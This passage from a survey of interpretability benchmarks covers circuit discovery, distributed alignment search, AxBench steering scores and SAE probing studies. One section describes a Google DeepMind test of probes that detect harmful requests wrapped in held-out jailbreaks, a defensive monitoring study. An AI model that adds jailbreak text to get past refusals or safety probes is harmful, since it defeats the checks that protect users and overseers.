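Every method finds much of the true circuit, but none finds it all, and the two columns rank the methods differently. EAP with averages is close to the top on the known circuit, but its CMD is about ten times that of the other methods. The CMD test uses counterfactual values, which favors methods that also used them to choose edges. Miller and colleagues found the same problem when they scored search algorithms under the wrong ablation. The InterpBench result also comes from only one model, whose circuit may be easier or harder to find than one that ordinary training produces. Still, differences of a few hundredths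 in CMD are a poor guide to which method is closer to the true mechanism.

### Swapping a carried digit

The causal-variable track scores a different kind of explanation, in which the researcher proposes an algorithm that might describe the model and claims that a particular part of the activations plays the role of one of the algorithm's intermediate variables. The theory behind this is causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares a neural network to the weather or an economy, where a few large variables can sometimes summarise many small interacting ones. A summary is correct if changing a large variable has the same effect as changing the small ones that make it up.

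MIB's example is addition with a carry. For 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the algorithm writes 2, carries 1, and answers 42. For 30 + 47, the ones digits add up to 7 and nothing carries. If the algorithm runs on 17 + 25 but takes its carry from 30 + 47, the tens digits add up to 3 and the answer is 32. To test a claim about where the model stores the carry, a researcher runs the model on 17 + 25, replaces only the part said to hold the carry with its value from 30 + 47, and checks whether the model answers 32.

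Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the algorithm's answer. The test is hard to pass by copying too much, because the model may answer 77 if the researcher replaces the whole activation near the end of the computation. Copying too little also fails, because the model keeps answering 42.

### Distributed alignment search

A model can store a variable in a combination of neurons rather than in individual ones. Suppose a model stores the carry in the sum of two neurons and something unrelated in their difference. Their values are (3, 1) on the first prompt and (0, 2) on the second. Replacing only the first neuron's value with its value from the second prompt gives (0, 1), which has neither the second prompt's sum nor the first prompt's difference. A correct swap gives (2, 0), which has the second prompt's sum of 2 and keeps the first prompt's difference of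 2.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns to make swaps of this kind. It rotates the activation so that the variable lies along a few of the new axes, exchanges the values on those axes, and rotates back:

$$h' = h_b + R^\top P R\,(h_c - h_b)$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the activations on the base prompt and the counterfactual, $R$ is the rotation, and $P$ keeps only the chosen number of axes. The researcher first chooses the layer, the token and the number of axes to keep. Training starts from an arbitrary $R$. For each pair of prompts, the algorithm supplies the answer that the swap should produce, and the model computes its own answer from $h'$. Gradient descent then adjusts $R$, but not the model, to make the algorithm's answer more probable.

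Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with simpler ways of choosing what to swap. One learns a mask that selects which neurons or SAE latents to swap. The simplest baseline swaps the entire activation. The table gives the average accuracy over layers that Arad and colleagues report, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets.

| | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 | Position of the right option, Gemma-2 | Country of a city, Gemma-2 |
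|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) | 77 (93) | 57 (67) |
| Masked neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) | 63 (84) | 53 (65) |
| Masked SAE latents | 32 (44) | 38 (55) | 51 (65) | 49 (56) |
| Entire activation | 29 (35) | 35 (45) | 44 (77) | 49 (57) |

DAS has the highest average in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and variable that Arad and colleagues list for addition, the colour questions and RAVEL. The exception is the carry in Gemma-2's addition, where DAS at its best layer does no better than swapping everything. This is odd because a rotation can reorder the axes, so DAS could in principle select any set of neurons that a mask could, given as many axes. The fault must therefore lie in the training or in the number of axes DAS had. No method locates this carry well, since the best reaches 44%. Gemma-2 may add without the kind of carry the algorithm uses. A low score would then be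 correct, so the score alone can't show whether the method is weak or the hypothesis is wrong.

SAE latents do no better than ordinary neurons. Averaged over layers, masked neurons are ahead in all 12 comparisons that include both, although sometimes by a single point. In the best layers, the SAE is ahead in three of the 12, each time by one point. This is an embarrassing result for a technique meant to improve on neurons as units of analysis. However, the track assumes that a researcher already has a hypothesis and labelled pairs of prompts to train on. People value SAEs partly because they can suggest hypotheses that nobody had thought of, which MIB doesn't test.

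### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the analysis of language models, invited researchers to compete on MIB in 2025. Four teams entered ten methods, eight of them for finding circuits.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. Their parallel version averages the scores that three kinds of attribution patching give to each edge. Their sequential version uses the scores from a fast method to initialize a slower method, which learns by gradient descent which edges to prune. A hybrid of the two versions had the highest CPR on all three model-task combinations they entered. On the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small, the hybrid scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs and 2.30 for exact patching.

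Nikankin and colleagues, two of whom also helped organise the competition, kept the existing edge scores but improved how edges are selected. They noticed that an edge could seem to help the right answer in one sample of prompts and hurt it in another. They discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign under bootstrap resampling, a method Méloux and colleagues had used to measure the instability of circuits. They also set a fixed quota for edges that help the answer and replaced the usual greedy choice of edges with an optimisation over the whole set.

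This entry's CMD scores are more modest than Arad and colleagues suggest in calling them especially strong. The entry did better than the existing method EAP-IG-activations in two of nine combinations, equally well in three and worse in four. Most of these differences are a few hundredths or less. The largest is on the colour questions in Llama-3.1, where the entry scored 0.45 and the older method scored a better 0.13. On the Mary and John sentences, the best older methods already scored between 0.01 and 0.03, so CMD has almost no room left to show progress on that task.

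A third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored entire paths from input to output instead of single edges. Like exact patching, this worked well on the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but badly in Qwen-2.5, with a CMD of 0.57. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner because the best method depends on the metric. They did not compare how much computation the methods need. None of the eight entries has a score on the InterpBench model, so the competition provides no evidence on whether the newer methods find more of a true circuit.

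The one team in the causal-variable track, Hirlimann and colleagues, added non-linear functions to DAS. One version passes the rotated activation through a small neural network during training, and a simpler one uses a single squashing function (tanh). On RAVEL in Llama-3.1, both versions had an average accuracy 8 to 12 percentage points higher than DAS, for example rising from 58 to 70 for a city's country. On the colour questions, the best gains were 3 or 4 points, which is within the noise of a 50-question test. On the carry variable in Llama-3.1, the simpler version scored 53 and DAS scored 54.

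Arad and colleagues said that the leaderboard would stay open after the competition, but it is unclear whether teams continued to submit methods in 2026. Researchers kept using the metrics elsewhere. Wizwand's *Multiple-Choice Question Answering on Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) MCQA (standard)*, an automatically compiled table of published results, lists CMD and CPR values from February 2026, some of them for models outside MIB's original four. Such results may not have been evaluated on the private test set, which is one of the benchmark's main safeguards.

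### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Higher scores from non-linear mappings don't necessarily show that a network uses the proposed algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs the task if the mapping may be arbitrarily complex. Interchange intervention accuracy would then be 100% for every such algorithm, whether or not the network uses it.

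The proof needs five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, so that no information about the input is lost. For any possible output, each layer must have some activation that would produce it. The network must have enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps, and it must solve the task. Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for language models, but acknowledge that the second or third fails in some settings.

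The addition example shows roughly why the result holds. Because every prompt leaves a different activation, a powerful enough mapping can identify 17 + 25 and 30 + 47 from their activations. When the researcher swaps the supposed carry, the result is a combination that never occurs in normal use, so the mapping can translate it into any activation, including one that makes the model answer 32. The swap can succeed on every pair of prompts even if the model never computed a carry, because the mapping did the addition.

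A rotation has far less freedom, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The original DAS therefore avoids the problem, but only by assuming that models store variables along straight directions, which some evidence suggests they don't always do. The dilemma in the title is that a linear mapping may miss variables the model uses, while a non-linear one may find variables the model doesn't use.

A proof that a mapping exists doesn't show that it can be trained, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train invertible neural networks as mappings for four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm for the Mary and John task had one variable, which recorded whether the first or second name in the sentence was repeated as the giver. Only the two largest models could do the task after training. With the non-linear mapping, the algorithm fitted all four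 almost perfectly while the models' weights were still random. In the largest model, a rotation came close to a perfect fit only after the model was trained, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own.

A smaller experiment used a network trained to judge whether two pairs of vectors match, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With rotations, accuracy dropped at the third layer, which a researcher would naturally take as evidence of where the network performs the computation. The drop disappeared with non-linear mappings. But one algorithm, which copies the first vector and computes the rest in a single step, stayed at about 50% accuracy under every mapping Sutter and colleagues tried. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their mapping. So the claim that any algorithm fits is true of unlimited mappings, but the mappings researchers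 can train still sometimes fail to fit an algorithm.

Testing generalisation is a better defence, because a mapping that has memorised answers should fail on unseen material. When Sutter and colleagues trained mappings on one set of names and tested them on another, accuracy was low. They describe the perfect mapping in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting and recommend that researchers give generalisation a central role. The defence is incomplete, because their mappings did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, even in random networks. Testing on new data therefore helps only if the data differ from the training data in the right way, as the new names did.

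It is unclear how far this undermines the shared-task entry. Arad and colleagues cite the argument and ask for more controls to rule out that the mapping has learned the variable by itself, but they also say that the entry's extra neural network operates only during training. If the final mapping is close to a plain rotation, it is much less able to create a variable than the mappings in the proof. The simpler entry also did about as well as the more powerful one, which would be surprising if expressive power alone produced the gains.

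Two checks would help to decide whether a high score comes from the model or the mapping. One is to train the same mapping on a copy of the model with random weights, where any high score must come from the mapping. The other is to test on names that are not in the training data, which MIB already does in its private test for the Mary and John task. Hirlimann and colleagues entered their methods for RAVEL, addition and the colour questions, but not for that task.

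## AxBench: steering and concept detection against simple baselines

In MIB, SAE latents were no better than ordinary neurons for locating a variable. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simple techniques on two tasks with more practical use: detecting a concept in text and steering a model towards it.

### Two tests on 500 concepts

The concepts are labels that a language model wrote for latents in Gemma Scope SAEs, so every concept has an SAE latent that supposedly represents it. The benchmark has 500 concepts each for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

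A language model also writes the example texts, some with the concept and some without. Stanford NLP's *AxBench*, the benchmark's software, can generate a concept's dataset for less than a cent. For detection, each method scores every text, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the text with the concept scores higher than the one without.

For steering, the model answers an ordinary instruction while the method pushes it towards the concept. GPT-4o-mini then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept ($s_c$), whether it follows the instruction ($s_i$) and whether it is fluent ($s_f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

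$$H = \frac{3}{1/s_c + 1/s_i + 1/s_f}$$

If any rating is 0, the harmonic mean $H$ is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 therefore give 0, while ratings of 1, 1 and 2 give $3/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2$. The ordinary average would be 1.33 in both cases. The stricter score is useful because a method can always get the concept into the text by steering hard enough, but doing so lowers the other two ratings.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give examples from their own use of the benchmark. They amplified a latent for China and asked the model for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The model wrote a guide to Beijing, which got 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction, so it scored 0 overall. When they amplified an "alcohol" latent, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. That answer got 2, 2 and 1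 on the same measures and scored 1.5 overall.

Each concept comes with ten instructions. Half of them serve to choose how strongly to steer, and the other half supply the score.

### Difference-in-means and ReFT-r1

The simplest method in the comparison is difference-in-means. It averages the model's activations over texts that contain the concept (the set $P$), does the same for texts that don't (the set $N$), and subtracts:

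$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} x$$

The method requires no training. A researcher detects the concept by measuring how far a new activation points along $v$, and steers the model by adding a multiple of $v$ to its activations.

ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, also uses one direction per concept but learns it by gradient descent. Training jointly optimizes the direction to detect the concept in text and to make the model more likely to produce text containing the concept when the direction is added to its activations.

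The SAE needs no training examples, because the benchmark uses the latent whose label is the concept. In a second version, called SAE-A, the researchers ignore the latents' labels and pick the latent that best separates labelled training texts. For the prompting baseline, another language model writes a prompt telling the model to include the concept, and the researchers put this prompt before the instruction instead of editing the activations.

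Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which also covers steering, gives these averages over the four settings:

| | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE-A (latent chosen with labelled texts) | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag-of-words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE (latent chosen by its label) | 0.695 | 0.165 |

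The SAE ranks the wrong text higher in about three of every ten pairs. Its steering score of 0.165 is about what a method would get if one answer in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0. Prompting scores more than five times as high, but still gets less than half of the maximum.

Trained methods have since caught up with prompting in some settings. HyperSteer, which uses a second network to produce steering vectors, averages 0.917 and ranks above prompting on the leaderboard. But it has results for only two of the four settings, and prompting averages 0.903 on those two, so they are nearly tied. The leaderboard's caption describes the steering metric as a win rate, but the scores are harmonic means, and some are above 1, which is impossible for a win rate.

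Other researchers have adopted the steering score for their own tasks. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026), for example, uses it to rate text steered towards the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning objectives.

### What a list of words can detect

The bag-of-words baseline is a classifier that uses only a text's word counts, not the model's internals. It scores 0.914, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.942 for the best method. Word counts alone therefore achieve 94% of the best method's improvement over guessing.

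This is probably because of how the texts were made. A language model asked to write about baseball will use words like "pitcher" and "inning", which seldom occur in texts on other subjects. A detector can then succeed by tracking vocabulary, so a high score is poor evidence that a method has found how the model represents the concept. SAE-A beats the word counts by only 0.003. Low scores can still reveal failures. Since vocabulary alone is enough to score 0.914, a latent that scores 0.695 must be missing something obvious or have the wrong label.

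The balance of examples also makes detection look easier than it would be in use. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the texts with a concept and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the two kinds are equally common, 90% of the flagged texts contain the concept. If texts without the concept are 100 times as common, only about 8% of the flagged texts contain it, because $0.9/(0.9 + 10) \approx 0.08$. The AUROC would be the same in both cases. The benchmark's software includes a version of the test with this 100-to-1 ratio, for applications where fewer than 1% of texts contain the concept.

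### Why better detectors did not steer better

Choosing the SAE latent with labelled texts closed 90% of the detection gap between the SAE and difference-in-means. It did not improve steering, where the score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

Detection depends on an SAE's encoder, while steering depends on its decoder directions. SAE-A chooses latents by their activity alone, so its choice doesn't depend on the decoder directions. Chanin had already shown the same problem in other detection tests by shuffling the decoder. A latent can also detect words the model has just read very accurately but have little effect on what the model writes next.

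The problem isn't confined to SAEs, since ordinary probes detect concepts almost perfectly and are the worst steering method in the table. A small example shows one way this can happen. Suppose that a concept raises the first of two neurons by 1, and that both neurons also fluctuate together for an unrelated reason. With $c$ for the concept (0 or 1) and $n$ for the fluctuation, the activation is

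$$x = (c + n,\; n)$$

The best probe subtracts the second neuron from the first, which cancels $n$ and leaves $c$, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. Difference-in-means gives $(1, 0)$, because $n$ averages out. Steering with the probe's direction pushes the second neuron down, even though the concept doesn't affect that neuron. This would explain why difference-in-means steers better than a probe that detects equally well, though the steering score for difference-in-means is also low, at 0.239.

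### Selecting latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that Wu and colleagues steered with the wrong latents. They distinguish latents that respond to particular words in the text (input features) from latents that make the model produce particular words (output features).

To tell them apart, they first work out which tokens a latent's direction promotes, by multiplying the direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into logits. This technique is called the logit lens. They keep the top 20 tokens. A latent's input score is the share of the tokens activating it most strongly that are among those 20. For the output score, they run the model on the phrase "In my experience," with the latent strongly amplified, and find whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability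 $p$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

For a token near the top of the ranking, the bracketed term is almost 1, so the score is roughly the increase in the token's probability due to steering. One latent in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B had an output score of 0.81 and promoted "hair". Moderate amplification made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. A latent in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Amplifying it had no visible effect until the text collapsed into repetitions of "school", as if the preceding word had been "primary".

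Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of the two Gemma-2 models. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones, and few latents had both. Latents with high output scores steered better. In steered texts of up to 20 tokens, the average number of tokens from a latent's top-20 list rose from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4 when the team kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.9. Part of this increase is expected, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

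AxBench is a more independent test because a judge rates the text against the label. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B. LoRA is a widely used finetuning method that trains small additions to the model's weights. Here, the additions are trained on texts that contain the concept.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues scored it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as Arad and colleagues scored it, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
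| SAE, only latents with $S_{\text{out}} \ge 0.1$ | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. The improvement is that large only relative to the score Wu and colleagues published. Within Arad and colleagues' own experiment, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the total gain over the published score was present before filtering.

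They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge might explain this head start. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AxBench computes a harmonic mean for each answer and then averages these, while Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over five answers and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer includes the concept and follows the instruction but is gibberish (2, 2, 0), and another is fluent and relevant but lacks the concept (0, 2, 2). Both score 0 by AxBench's method. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score, so it favours the SAE in a table where the other methods were scored by AxBench's method.

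The filter also changes the set of concepts, because it drops a concept from the average when the labelled latent has a low output score, instead of looking for a better latent. In the earlier sample of random latents, a much weaker threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting had to steer towards all 500 concepts, and some of the dropped ones may be hard for any method. A fair comparison would score every method on the concepts that remain after filtering.

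A later result avoids most of these problems. Gerlach's *SAELogits* summarises a master's thesis on a method that picks several latents whose activity is characteristic of a concept, checks their meaning and adds their directions together. The project's *Results* page reports a score of 0.351 at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, on all 500 concepts and with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. This is two and a half times the original SAE score and more than twice the difference-in-means score (0.158). Better selection of latents therefore helps under comparable conditions, but the method still scores below ReFT-r1 and reaches a third of prompting's score.

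### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen doubted the labels as well as the latents. They used posts that users had tagged by topic on 11 Stack Exchange forums, covering subjects from cooking to law, instead of asking a language model what each latent represents. They counted a latent as predicting a tag for a post if it was active on more than a threshold share of the post's tokens. They then compared these predictions with the real tags using a version of F1 that corrects for how common each tag is.

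Jørgensen and Hansen ignored tags that occurred fewer than 50 times and latents with an output score below 0.001. They kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag from each forum. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with each latent at layers 17 and 32, on 20 instructions, and chose the strength for each pair by cross-validation. They report that Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all latents.

On several forums, the average score was about the same as the LoRA result that Wu and colleagues had reported. Jørgensen and Hansen show their averages only in a chart, but LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580, roughly 55% of prompting's score of about 1.07. They acknowledge that steering with SAEs is still not fully competitive with prompting, although they say in their paper's subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines".

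The comparison with LoRA is also uneven. LoRA had to steer towards the concepts in AxBench, whereas the SAE steered towards the tags it had matched best. Prompting scored clearly higher on the tags than on the original labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen think this may be because the tags are simpler. LoRA would probably have gained from simpler labels too, but they did not test it on the tags.

Jørgensen and Hansen ran a more reassuring control than Arad and colleagues, whose unfiltered test scored well above the published results. They ran 100 random latents with the original labels through their own version of the test and got scores close to those of Wu and colleagues, so the improvement can't come mainly from a more generous judge or from tuning the steering strength. In another experiment, they compared random latents with ones their pipeline had selected, keeping the original labels for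 both groups. The selected latents steered better, even when the pipeline hadn't used the output score to select them, so part of the gain comes from choosing different latents and not just from describing them better.

This last result seems at odds with the failure of SAE-A, which also chose latents by their activity on labelled texts. However, SAE-A had to return a latent for every concept, even when the match was poor, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches. They also measured how much of a post a latent covered, whereas SAE-A used the latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, so a latent for a single telling word could score well.

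Steering nearly matched prompting on the concept rating alone, so the difference in the overall score comes mostly from fluency and instruction-following. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm that a label describes what a latent does. They failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same pipeline, so the positive result covers one model.

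Some of the concept ratings are doubtful. When asked to clarify the sentence "The chicken is ready to eat" with a "cavalry" latent amplified, the model began to write about a hungry horse. With a "Spain" latent amplified, it wrote code comments in Spanish. The judge rated both answers 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students tended to be more generous than GPT-4o-mini on some ratings, but the trial found no clear evidence that the judge favours one steering method over another.

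Supervision also removes part of the appeal of SAEs, which were supposed to find a model's concepts without labelled data. Anyone with labelled texts can compute a difference in means or train ReFT-r1 directly. AxBench generates such texts for less than a cent per concept, so avoiding labels saves little when the concept is known in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen's pipeline still has the advantage of labelling many latents in one pass over a tagged collection, and it could be used on images or brain recordings, where a language model can't easily write the labels.

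### Missing directions, overlooked latents and wrong labels

A low steering score for an SAE can mean that the dictionary has no direction for the concept, that it has one but the researcher chose another latent, or that the latent works and its label is wrong. AxBench's score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Wrong labels can affect the two tests differently. Suppose a latent is active only on text about goalkeepers but has the label "sport". It will do badly at detection because it misses most texts about sport, but steering with it produces text about goalkeepers, which a judge should accept as sport. If a latent for sport in general has the label "goalkeepers", steering with it may produce text about tennis, which the judge will score 0. In both cases the SAE contains a useful direction but loses points because a language model described it wrongly.

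Jørgensen and Hansen's results are good evidence that useful directions exist for some concepts. But they kept at most 550 pairs per layer, from dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, and excluded tags without a good match. Their results therefore show that some latents steer well, not that an SAE has a latent for whatever concept a user needs. Wu and colleagues tested something closer to this stronger claim, although their concepts were only as reliable as the labels.

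Later work has focused most on finding the right latent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) scored 90 SAEs on interpretability with SAEBench and on steering with AxBench. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of about 0.3, so in a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better at steering only about 65% of the time (ignoring ties). The study proposes choosing latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's next-token probabilities, which is similar to the output score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the latents most correlated with a behaviour were not the best choice. Latents with directions similar to a probe's were about equally good for steering, which suggests that a concept may be split between several latents and that using only one wastes the rest.

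Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict a latent's steerability without running the model, using how close its direction is to those of its neighbours in the dictionary. This closeness correlated with the steering strength each latent needed, with an absolute rank correlation of up to 0.55. In Qwen3-8B, however, it predicted only whether a latent could steer at all, and it was less predictive in the deep layers of both models studied.

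A researcher would have to try every latent to establish that a direction is missing. Arad and colleagues needed about six seconds on one graphics card to compute a latent's output score, so a dictionary of 16,000 latents would take a little over a day. But the output score doesn't involve the concept, and judging the steered texts costs more. Arad and colleagues paid $65 for their AxBench ratings. If that covered all 1,000 pairs of concept and latent, rating every latent in such a dictionary would cost about $1,000 for one concept and half a million dollars for 500. Jørgensen and Hansen also considered it infeasible to test every latent with every label. Discarding latents with low output scores first would make the search much cheaper, but could miss directions that influence the text without promoting any particular word.

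## Usefulness on practical tasks as the standard

AxBench took its concepts from the labels of SAE latents, and few users would have asked for those concepts. A stricter proposal is to judge interpretability methods on tasks people already care about and compare them with whatever those people would otherwise use. For example, anyone with labelled requests can check whether a classifier built with an interpretability method catches more harmful ones than the alternative.

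### Adding SAEs to a toolbox

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) applied this standard to probing. An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer of them, and this should help most when the data are poor.

They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, which the sae-probes test now also uses. The tasks include deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page, whether one sentence follows from another and whether an athlete plays basketball. For each text, they took Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token. The SAE probe chooses latents the same way as SAEBench's sparse probing, but uses 16 or 128 of them. The five baselines are logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees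 and a small neural network, all applied to the raw activation.

Kantamneni and colleagues then compared two toolboxes, one with only the baselines $B$ and one that also contained the SAE probes $S$. On each dataset, a researcher would pick the method with the best AUROC on validation data and use it on new test data. The contribution of SAEs is

$$\Delta = \text{test}\Big(\arg\max_{m \in B \cup S} \text{val}(m)\Big) - \text{test}\Big(\arg\max_{m \in B} \text{val}(m)\Big)$$

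A small example shows why this is fairer than a single contest:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| SAE probe | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Toolbox with both | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A direct comparison of the two methods would show a tie and miss the SAE's value on task 3. But if decision trees already scored 0.86 on that task, the SAE would add nothing, and comparing it only with logistic regression would not reveal this. Choosing methods on validation data also stops researchers from trying many SAEs and reporting the one that did best on the test. A new tool can even lower the toolbox's score if its validation results overstate how well it works.

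With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAEs slightly lowered the average test score. The harder conditions gave these results:

| Condition | What varied | Compared with | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolbox of baselines | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Toolbox of baselines | No average gain |
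| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression | No average gain |
| Distribution shift | Test texts translated, reworded or otherwise altered (8 datasets) | Logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two conditions allowed only direct comparisons between one method and another, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. The fairer test therefore covers only half of the difficult conditions.

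In one failure under distribution shift, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, because it didn't activate on the French translation. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate this limitation.

The strength of the baseline also changed the result. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest activation across the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled latents this way, the share of datasets on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the baselines a comparable improvement, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7%. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper describes a sample of 60, so the differences come from only a few datasets. The team recalls in *Takeaways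 From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once it found a strong baseline.

SAEs did help the team find faults in datasets. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, a latent for punctuation separated the two classes well because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. But the team could also find this fault by running an ordinary probe over other text and checking where it responded most strongly.

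### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

At about the same time, Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on a single safety task. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. The task they chose was detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests with jailbreaks, which are text added to get past a model's refusals.

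The training data combined harmful requests from one collection with harmless ones from another. The team added four jailbreaks to harmful requests and wrote harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones asking how many words a dangerous request contained. The out-of-distribution test used other collections, two new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous request. A probe that had learned only what the training prompts looked like should fail this test.

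An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution test. The team had expected a small set of meaningful concepts to generalize well. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

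The SAE's reconstruction itself had lost some of the relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on it instead of on the original activation, performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.05 on the new ones.

Two features of the test worked against SAEs. The baseline scored 0.999, so the test could show SAEs doing worse but not better. Smith and colleagues had also used SAE latents to clean the data, after noticing from one latent that only the harmless collection contained questions. Without this cleaning, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks. They acknowledge this second problem, though they think they could have found the flaw in the data by other means.

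The team decided to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of several results, including the probing study, failed attempts at unlearning and the AxBench steering results. These results are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both probing studies. Smith and colleagues thought that the field had invested too much in SAEs and should stop concentrating on small gains in reconstruction and sparsity. They still expected SAEs to help with debugging mysterious behaviour, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

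### The discovery objection

Readers of the post objected that the test was unfair to SAEs, whose main appeal is that they can discover concepts without labels. Both probing studies started from a concept that people had already defined and labelled, which is what supervised probes are designed for.

One commenter added that the model may not share the benchmark's idea of harm. Suppose the model's concept agrees with the human labels in 98% of cases. A perfect SAE would find the model's concept, so it would lose to a probe trained on the labels even though it described the model more accurately. The commenter also argued that a probe on latents can learn only a subset of what a linear probe can. This isn't quite right, because a latent switches on only above a threshold, so a probe on latents can represent some patterns that a linear probe can't.

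Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, expected that sparse probes might not generalise much better even if an SAE had decomposed the activations perfectly. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, a hypothesis that isn't about SAEs. He thought a fairer test would let people read the latents and exclude the irrelevant ones, as in the SHIFT procedure. This could matter most when no available data separate the unwanted concept from the intended one.

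These are good reasons not to treat losing a probing comparison as proof that a dictionary is wrong, but they are a weaker defence of SAEs' usefulness. Smith and colleagues had considered that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, but replied that people need to detect it anyway. They also argued that if SAEs were a large advance, it should be easier to find tasks on which they beat the alternatives.

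The objection also leaves open how to tell whether SAEs are good at discovery. A latent that suggests an interesting hypothesis is useful only if the hypothesis is true and the researcher would otherwise have missed it or taken longer to find it, and researchers can measure both.

### Proxy tasks for understanding

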